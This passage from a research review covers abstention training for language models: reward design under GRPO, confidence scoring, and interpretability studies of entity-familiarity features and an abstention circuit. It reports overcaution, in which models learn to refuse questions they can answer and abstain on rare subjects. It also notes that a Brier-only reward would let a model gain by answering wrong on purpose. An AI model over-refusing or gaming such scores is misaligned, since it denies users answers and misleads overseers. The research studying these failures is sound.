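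Another experiment with Qwen2.5 varied the abstention reward from −1 to 0. At −1, abstaining was no better than a wrong answer, and the model answered nearly everything. At −0.9, a model should abstain only if its chance of being right is below 5%, yet the answer rate dropped sharply. Raising the reward further made little difference.

GRPO's arithmetic may explain part of this. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. In a group of four wrong answers and one abstention, the abstention's adjusted reward is 2 and each wrong answer's is −0.5, whether abstaining earns −0.9 or 0.5. The exact reward for abstaining matters only in groups that contain abstentions, right answers and wrong answers.

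*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically what happens under GRPO when a model abstains so often that a group rarely contains more than one answer. Every penalty for a wrong answer then has the same effect as a penalty of 1. A developer who sets the penalty c to 4.5, aiming for a threshold of 82%, would in that case be training the model towards a threshold of 50%.

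A narrow range of answer rates can be appropriate. If a model's chance of being right is close to 0% or 100% on most questions, thresholds of 25% and 75% will select nearly the same questions. But that would not explain why Llama answered more questions when abstaining became more rewarding.

### Learning to refuse nearly everything

Che and colleagues also study a more severe failure, in which a model stops answering even questions it knows. Suppose c is 3 and the model has a 90% chance of being right on half of the questions and a 20% chance on the rest. Answering earns an average of 0.6 points on the easier questions and −2.2 on the harder ones. A model that answers everything averages −0.8, while one that refuses everything averages 0. The best policy is to answer only the easier questions, which averages 0.3.

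If training first makes the model refuse questions of all kinds more often, the average reward rises from −0.8 towards zero. This looks like progress, although the model is giving fewer useful answers. Further training should make it answer the easier questions again, but this may happen extremely slowly.

Let s be the model's probability of answering and v the raw score behind it, so that s = 1 / (1 + exp(−v)). The slope of the expected reward with respect to v is

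s(1 − s) × [p − c(1 − p)]

Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Its slope, for a penalty of weight β and an original score v₀, is

β × s(1 − s) × (v − v₀)

Both contain the factor s(1 − s), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time but only about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand times. So the reward for answering easy questions and the penalty for moving away from the original model have very little effect once the model refuses nearly everything.

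This failure can happen only if answering every question loses points on average and the decisions for different questions depend on shared parameters. If training could adjust the decision for each question separately, the model would approach the intended threshold.

Che and colleagues tested the prediction on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a mix of easier and harder questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. The model's first word determined whether it answered or refused. On 500 held-out easier questions, the median probability of answering fell from 100% to below 1% within ten training steps. When they forced the model to answer those questions, it still got 94–97% right, so it had learned to refuse but had not lost the knowledge. When they removed the rewards for the harder questions, the median stayed at 100%.

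In a single run, a 7B model collapsed in the same way by step ten and began answering again about 6,000 steps later. The researchers designed the training mixture to meet their conditions and have not tested ordinary refusals without a fixed first word.

The low answer rates in the TruthRL experiments are a milder problem. After TruthRL training, Qwen2.5 answered about a fifth of PopQA questions, although it would have got most of the questions wrong if it had answered them all. Training with a penalty for wrong answers can therefore make a model answer far fewer questions without making it abstain on all of them.

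### Leaving the decision outside the model

Che's team propose that the model should always answer during training and also report a confidence q between 0 and 1. A developer can apply a threshold to q later. They score the report with the Brier rule,

1 − (Y − q)²

where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. On average, this score is highest when q equals the chance of being right.

The rule needs a separate reward for correctness, because a model could otherwise score higher by giving wrong answers on purpose. A model that has a 30% chance of being right and reports 30% confidence earns an average Brier score of 0.79, but it would earn 1 by giving a wrong answer and reporting 0%. If a right answer earns 2 extra points, the honest attempt averages 1.39 and the deliberate error still earns 1.

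With this training, the 1.5B model's coverage rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy from 43% to 69%. The researchers read its confidence from its internal features, so they have not shown that its written answers would express the same confidence.

Zhang and colleagues also separate answering from abstaining. They train a model only to answer correctly, then use another method to estimate its confidence and reject answers that fall below a threshold. To compare this fairly with trained abstention, they choose the threshold so that both systems answer the same share of questions.

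They also calculate how much of any difference comes from better answers and how much from better refusals. Suppose a model initially gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. After abstention training, it refuses 30 questions, including 25 it originally got wrong, and corrects a net five other answers. It makes 40 − 25 − 5 = 10 errors in 70 answers, an error rate of 14%. A separate estimator that refused equally well, without changing the answers, would leave 15 errors, or 21%.

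Across the nine combinations of model and dataset, the original models had got wrong 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL's models refused. For an estimator that samples ten answers and measures how much their meanings differ, the figure was 84.6%. TruthRL therefore selected questions to refuse about as well as a method that needs no training, and its lower error rate came from better answers.

Training for accuracy removed most of the remaining difference. These are the average error rates when every system answered as many questions as TruthRL with its usual reward:

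| System | Average error rate |
|---|---|
| Original model, confidence from sampled answers | 31.3% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% |
| Trained for accuracy, confidence from sampled answers | 27.4% |
| Trained for accuracy, confidence from internal features | 26.0% |

Across all three abstention rewards, the system that used internal features averaged 1.5 points fewer errors than TruthRL and did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. But the advantage came entirely from Qwen3-8B, where it was about five points. On the other two models, TruthRL was better by an average of 0.3 points. The separate estimator beat R-Tuning by 8.1 points and UCPO, another reinforcement learning method, by 9.4 points.

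The results make a strong practical case for a separate estimator, since one trained model can then serve applications with different tolerances for error. The case on accuracy is weaker, because the estimator usually does about as well as TruthRL and sometimes better. The results don't show how well either approach transfers to other data, because Zhang and colleagues trained every system on questions from the same dataset they tested it on. Their internal-feature estimator learned from graded answers to those questions, and Kamath and colleagues' calibrator, which also learned from graded answers, improved little on unfamiliar data. Trained abstention could still have an advantage on such data.

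### Abstention in current models

Some evaluations of frontier models now penalize wrong answers. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong one. According to Che and colleagues, at least 33 of more than 36 frontier models in its 2025 results scored below zero. Those models gave more wrong answers than right ones, so they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

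The same scoring reverses the order of OpenAI's o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini gave slightly more right answers, but with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, it scores −51 per 100 questions. The newer model scores −4 because it abstains more often, though it would score 0 if it never answered.

Scale and reasoning ability did not guarantee good abstention in Liang and colleagues' tests either. DeepSeek-R1 refused 52% of the unanswerable questions in their main test, compared with 68% for the much smaller Abstain-R1. On Abstain-QA, DeepSeek-R1 refused only 9%. These frontier results all come from models older than the leading ones of late 2026.

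Developers have also begun to train large general-purpose models to abstain. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes six open models with up to 375 billion parameters. The team used reinforcement learning to train separate versions of the largest model for five areas, one of which combined instruction following with abstention, and then merged their weights into one model.

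To make the abstention data, the team collected passages from public sources and had a language model write short factual questions about them. A language model then checked that the passage supported each answer and decided whether the question still had a reliable answer without the passage. Questions about general facts and clearly dated historical facts kept their answers. If the answer depended on a particular product, version, jurisdiction or date, the target became [IDK]. This included questions about a product's calories, because manufacturers can change recipes.

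These labels depend on the question, not on what the model has learned. Questions about product calories or current statistics will often have [IDK] as their target, so a model could learn to refuse questions on those topics. It might then refuse a question that included the exact product and date, even if it had learned the answer.

A later step does depend on what a model knows. The team generated four responses to each question, using a prompt that allowed abstention. They kept correct answers and abstentions and discarded wrong or partly correct answers. If a model answers a question correctly twice, answers wrongly once and abstains once, the training data keeps two answers and one abstention. If it never answers correctly, only its abstentions remain. This method resembles the Multisample method of Yang and colleagues, except that it discards wrong answers instead of turning them into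 abstentions. It therefore produces no abstentions for questions that the model always answers confidently but wrongly. If a different model generates the responses, the abstentions will also reflect that model's gaps in knowledge, as happened when Cheng and colleagues trained Llama 2 on labels from Baichuan2.

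## Signals of knowledge inside the model

Refusal targets and rewards can make a model selective only if something inside it differs between the questions it can answer and those it can't. Kang and colleagues' blind-guess explanation assumes that such a difference exists. If the model already has this signal after pretraining, and the signal covers many subjects, refusal training may only have to connect it to the words "I don't know". Otherwise, the training has to build a signal from whatever cues separate the two kinds of question in its own examples.

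### Training a model to predict its own success

In an early test, reported in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) trained models to predict, before writing any answer, whether they would answer a question correctly. The researchers called the predicted probability P(IK), for "I know".

Each model first answered every TriviaQA training question 30 times. If 20 answers were right, the training data contained the question 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know", so a perfectly fitted model would predict "I know" with a probability of 67%. The researchers added a small output layer to make this prediction and then trained the whole network.

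They tested the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, on TriviaQA and on tasks that have little in common with it. The AUROC here measures how well the prediction separates questions the model got right more than half the time from the rest:

| Test questions | Trained on TriviaQA | Trained on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 86.4% | 87.3% |
| Arithmetic | 92.8% | 98.7% |
| Python functions | 68.7% | 88.1% |
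| Story completion | 60.6% | 85.3% |
| School maths problems | 62.4% | 75.2% |

Training on trivia alone transferred well to arithmetic, perhaps because hard sums are easy to recognise, but only weakly to the other tasks. Neither training set included the school maths problems, so the last row shows that training on more tasks helped with a new one. The confidence levels transferred less well than the rankings. The model trained on trivia was mostly underconfident on other tasks, and it gave such low predictions to nearly all the story completions that a threshold chosen on trivia would have rejected most of them.

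The predictions also responded to information in the prompt, although training had used only bare questions. Asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the model gave a P(IK) of 18%. P(IK) rose to 78% when the researchers put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question. With maths problems, hints from unrelated problems lowered the prediction, but wrong hints for the given problem partly misled the model.

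Kadavath and colleagues also put the same questions to two models with different knowledge, which is the most demanding test of a knowledge boundary. The two 12-billion-parameter models had the same design. Model A had seen a high-quality text collection four times in pretraining, while model B had seen it once, along with a larger amount of ordinary web text. The researchers trained each to predict its own success, then looked at the questions that only one of them answered correctly:

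| | 650 questions only A got right | 826 questions only B got right |
|---|---|---|
| A's average prediction | 46.3% | 40.8% |
| B's average prediction | 40.9% | 47.7% |

Each model was more confident on the questions that it alone could answer. If the predictions reflected only how hard a question is in general, both models should have been more confident on the same set. But the differences are only about six points, so most of what the models had learned to predict was probably general difficulty.

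Even six points could come from the labels. If B's web text covered more pop music, for example, its labels would teach it to predict success on pop music questions. To check this, the researchers also trained each model on the other's labels. B predicted B's successes better than A did, with an AUROC of 87.2% against 84.6%. For A's successes, both scored 86.3%. Access to its own internal state therefore helped B but made no difference for A.

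These experiments are now mainly of historical interest because they used pretrained models from 2022 and took predictions from an added output layer rather than from generated text. Researchers have since looked for signals that are present before anyone trains a model to report what it knows.

### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for signals of knowledge inside Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and left out the rest.

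A transformer represents each token by a long vector that changes from layer to layer. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that approximates such a vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Here the d's are the directions, b is a constant vector, and most of the activations a are zero for any given token. A direction often corresponds to something recognizable, and researchers then call it a feature.

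For each feature, the researchers took the share of known names on which it was active and subtracted the share of unknown names on which it was active. They calculated this score separately for players, films, cities and songs, then chose the feature with the highest minimum score across the four. A feature that worked fairly well for all four types would therefore rank above one that worked very well for players but not for cities. To find a feature for unknown names, they reversed the subtraction and used the same selection rule.

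The features that best separated known from unknown names were in the middle layers. In the 2-billion-parameter model, a known-name feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and an unknown-name feature was active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The unknown-name features were also more active on the titles of 283 real songs released after the models' training data ended, which suggests that they respond to more than the odd look of altered names.

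The researchers then tested whether the features affect refusals. They used the chat version of the smaller model and 100 questions about unknown names. To strengthen a feature, they added a multiple of its direction to the model's vectors:

x_new = x + αd

Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model refuse almost every question, and in one example it refused a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-name feature slightly reduced refusals. The unmodified model refused to answer a question about Wilson Brown, an invented player, but made up an answer with the known-name feature strengthened. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

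The added vectors were about twice as long as the originals, so this experiment shows what an extreme signal can do, not what the model normally relies on. Removing the signal is a better test. The researchers changed every weight matrix W that writes to these vectors so that it could no longer write along the unknown-name direction, which has length 1:

W_new = W − W d dᵀ

Refusals fell sharply, which suggests that the model's ordinary refusals depended on this direction.

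The autoencoders learned their features from the base model, before Google fine-tuned it for chat. Google's report on Gemma 2 mentions fine-tuning data that encouraged refusals to reduce hallucinations. Ferrando and colleagues infer that fine-tuning repurposed an existing mechanism. Their results are the most direct support for the view that refusal training teaches a model to put an existing signal of familiarity into words.

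The features also affect how the model recalls facts. Certain attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, retrieve facts about a name. They give less weight to unknown names than to known ones, and strengthening the unknown-name feature also reduced the weight they gave to known names. A steered model may therefore refuse partly because it can no longer retrieve the fact, and not only because the feature marks the name as unknown.

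When the researchers asked the model whether it was sure it knew a name, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. Strengthening the features shifted these answers in the expected directions, but the known-name feature had only a slight effect. A model can evidently have a usable signal that a name is unfamiliar and still misreport what it knows.

### Refusal as the default

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) introduces a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. The researchers mapped which features strengthen or suppress others as the model responds. They found that features linked to the assistant's role in a chat directly activate features for being unable to answer, and that features for names in general activate "unknown name" features. When a name is familiar, other features suppress this default, and the model answers.

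In this arrangement, the model refuses unless there is evidence that a name is familiar, so it doesn't have to detect that a name is unknown. That would explain how refusals could extend to invented names that no training example mentioned.

The same arrangement can fail when the model recognizes a name but doesn't know the fact asked for. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*, recognition then switches off the refusal and the model may hallucinate. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* reports that Claude at first declined to answer a question about Michael Batkin, an invented person, but began to make things up when the researchers injected signals of familiarity. The experiment confirms that the signal can override a refusal, but it doesn't show how many ordinary hallucinations arise this way.

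### Familiar names and missing facts

A signal tied to a name is seriously limited as a guide to knowledge because it is the same for every question about that name. A model might know that Lee Alvin DuBridge was a physicist but not where he was born. If refusals depended only on his name, the model would answer both questions or refuse both. The labels that Ferrando's team used also apply to names, so the model could still have gotten some facts about a "known" player wrong.

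Recognition also seems to emerge at smaller model sizes than reliable knowledge. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) examines a family of Polish language models. At 1.5 billion parameters, a simple classifier reading the model's internal vectors could already tell famous names from fabricated ones almost perfectly, and the signal transferred between athletes, cities, writers and musicians. The smallest model was poor at answering questions about the famous names without inventing details, but performance improved steeply up to 11 billion parameters. The comparison uses only very famous and entirely invented names, so it doesn't show how well the signal works for moderately obscure people.

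The forum post *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* reports that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when prompted in Arabic, yet steering with its name-recognition features still worked as usual. Those features evidently don't depend on whether the answer is right.

Recognition is imperfect even in current models. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna answered that they recognized a specific person for 14% to 20% of the made-up names used as controls. These results come from the models' answers rather than measurements of their internal features, so the errors could come from the recognition signal or from how the models report it.

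*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) warns that a system that abstains on unfamiliar names will abstain more often on rare subjects. Some of these abstentions would be over-refusals, because the model may have learned the one fact a user wants about an obscure person.

Ferrando's team also searched an older 2-billion-parameter Gemma chat model for features whose activity differed between questions it went on to answer correctly and incorrectly, leaving out those it refused. The best feature had an AUROC of 73.2%. In ordinary text, it was active on statements about missing information, such as a report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation. The signal is much weaker than the one for names, and part of it may come from familiarity with names, since the model presumably made more errors on unfamiliar ones.

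### The Commit-Abstain Circuit

Recognizing names doesn't help when a question uses familiar words but lacks a necessary detail. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how ten models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, respond to unanswerable questions. They used the datasets KUQ, which has questions about things nobody knows; SQuAD 2.0; and MuSiQue, whose questions need several documents, one of which is missing from the unanswerable versions.

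They measured each model's preference just before it produced its first token. They compiled 17 tokens that usually begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately", "Cannot" and "Unknown", and calculated

margin = highest score of any other token − highest score of an abstention token

A positive margin means the model is about to answer. The sign of the margin matched the classification of the full response, based on its wording, in 97.6% of cases. The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 81%, but it was positive for 27% of the unanswerable ones.

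This measure can count a good response as a failure. One passage reported that many of the Labour Party's key figures had lost their seats in the Scottish Parliament, and the question asked which party's key figures had returned. Ministral 3B responded that Labour's key figures did not return. The researchers treat this response as a failure to abstain, although it arguably corrects the question's false premise.

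To find the parts of each model that determine the margin, the researchers selected 72 to 87 candidate components, made up of attention heads and MLP layers (which process each token separately). They gave each component an adjustable gate between 0 (off) and 1 (on) and trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They repeated the training with added pressure to open every gate, and again with pressure to close every gate. They labelled components that stayed on despite pressure to close "commitment-promoting", and those that stayed off despite pressure to open "abstention-promoting". Together, these made up 2% to 12% of a model's components.

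The labels "commitment-promoting" and "abstention-promoting" are misleading, because a gate stays open when its component raises the margin more on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones. Suppose a component adds nothing to the margin on answerable questions and subtracts 2 on unanswerable ones. It is an ideal abstention signal, but the method would call it commitment-promoting. The paper gives the example of a component that adds about 0.3 on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones. This component pushes the model to answer mainly when the question is unanswerable, yet the method calls it abstention-promoting.

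This helps to explain what happened when the researchers removed each group:

| Components removed | Switched from abstaining to answering | Switched from answering to abstaining | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Commitment-promoting" | 31.7% | 3.4% | −17 points |
| "Abstention-promoting" | 17.1% | 7.8% | −3 points |

Removing the components that supposedly promote commitment made the models answer more often, which Nguyen and colleagues call counterintuitive. The result is less surprising if these components contain much of the signal that a question is unanswerable. Removing the same number of other components, chosen at random, lowered the AUROC by only 7 points.

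The other group acts more like a general caution setting. When the researchers tripled its output, the models answered fewer of the unanswerable questions (19.7%, down from 29.6%) but also declined more of the answerable ones (41.5%, up from 32.0%). Changing a threshold would do much the same. The researchers' explanation is that commitment builds up in the earlier layers and later abstention signals are too weak to reverse it. That explanation relies on the labels, so it is less certain than the finding that a small set of components has a large effect on the margin.

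The models also did not use all of this information in their own decisions. A small network trained on the contributions of the circuit's components judged answerability correctly 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the sign of the margin. A similar network trained on other components reached 69.4%.

The small network, without further training, raised average accuracy on two new datasets, from 87% to 92% on HotpotQA and from 67% to 76% on SelfAware. These averages include two larger models, for which the researchers located new circuits. However, both datasets resemble ones used in training. SelfAware and KUQ both contain questions with no definite answer, and the questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue require several facts but come without the passages needed to answer them.

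It is unclear whether different kinds of unanswerable question share a circuit. The researchers located one circuit per model using all three datasets combined, and did not compare circuits from each dataset, so the circuit could contain one general mechanism or several specialized ones. The small network also improved accuracy unevenly, by 22 points on KUQ but only 8 on SQuAD 2.0 and 7 on MuSiQue. The obvious next experiment is to locate a circuit using KUQ alone, remove it, and see whether the model still abstains on SQuAD 2.0. The study also leaves out answerable questions whose answers the model doesn't know, which are the main concern of refusal training.

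### Which signal training uses

A familiarity signal already present in the model could explain why Becker and colleagues' rewritten training data helped more with invented concepts than with false premises. However, refusal training doesn't necessarily use a signal just because researchers can read it out of the model. Fine-tuning could instead tie refusals to a topic that was common among the unknown training questions. The model would still contain a general signal of unfamiliarity, which a separate confidence estimator might be able to use.

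The removal experiment by Ferrando's team comes closest to identifying what refusals depend on. But the team used a finished chat model and did not choose its fine-tuning data, so the experiment can't show how that dependence arose or which training examples produced it.

A more direct experiment would find a base model's direction for unknown names, fine-tune the model to refuse questions about unknown athletes only, check that the refusals extend to unknown films, and then remove the direction. If refusals disappeared for both athletes and films, the training probably connected refusal to the general signal. If refusals about athletes remained, the model must also have learned some other cue for them.
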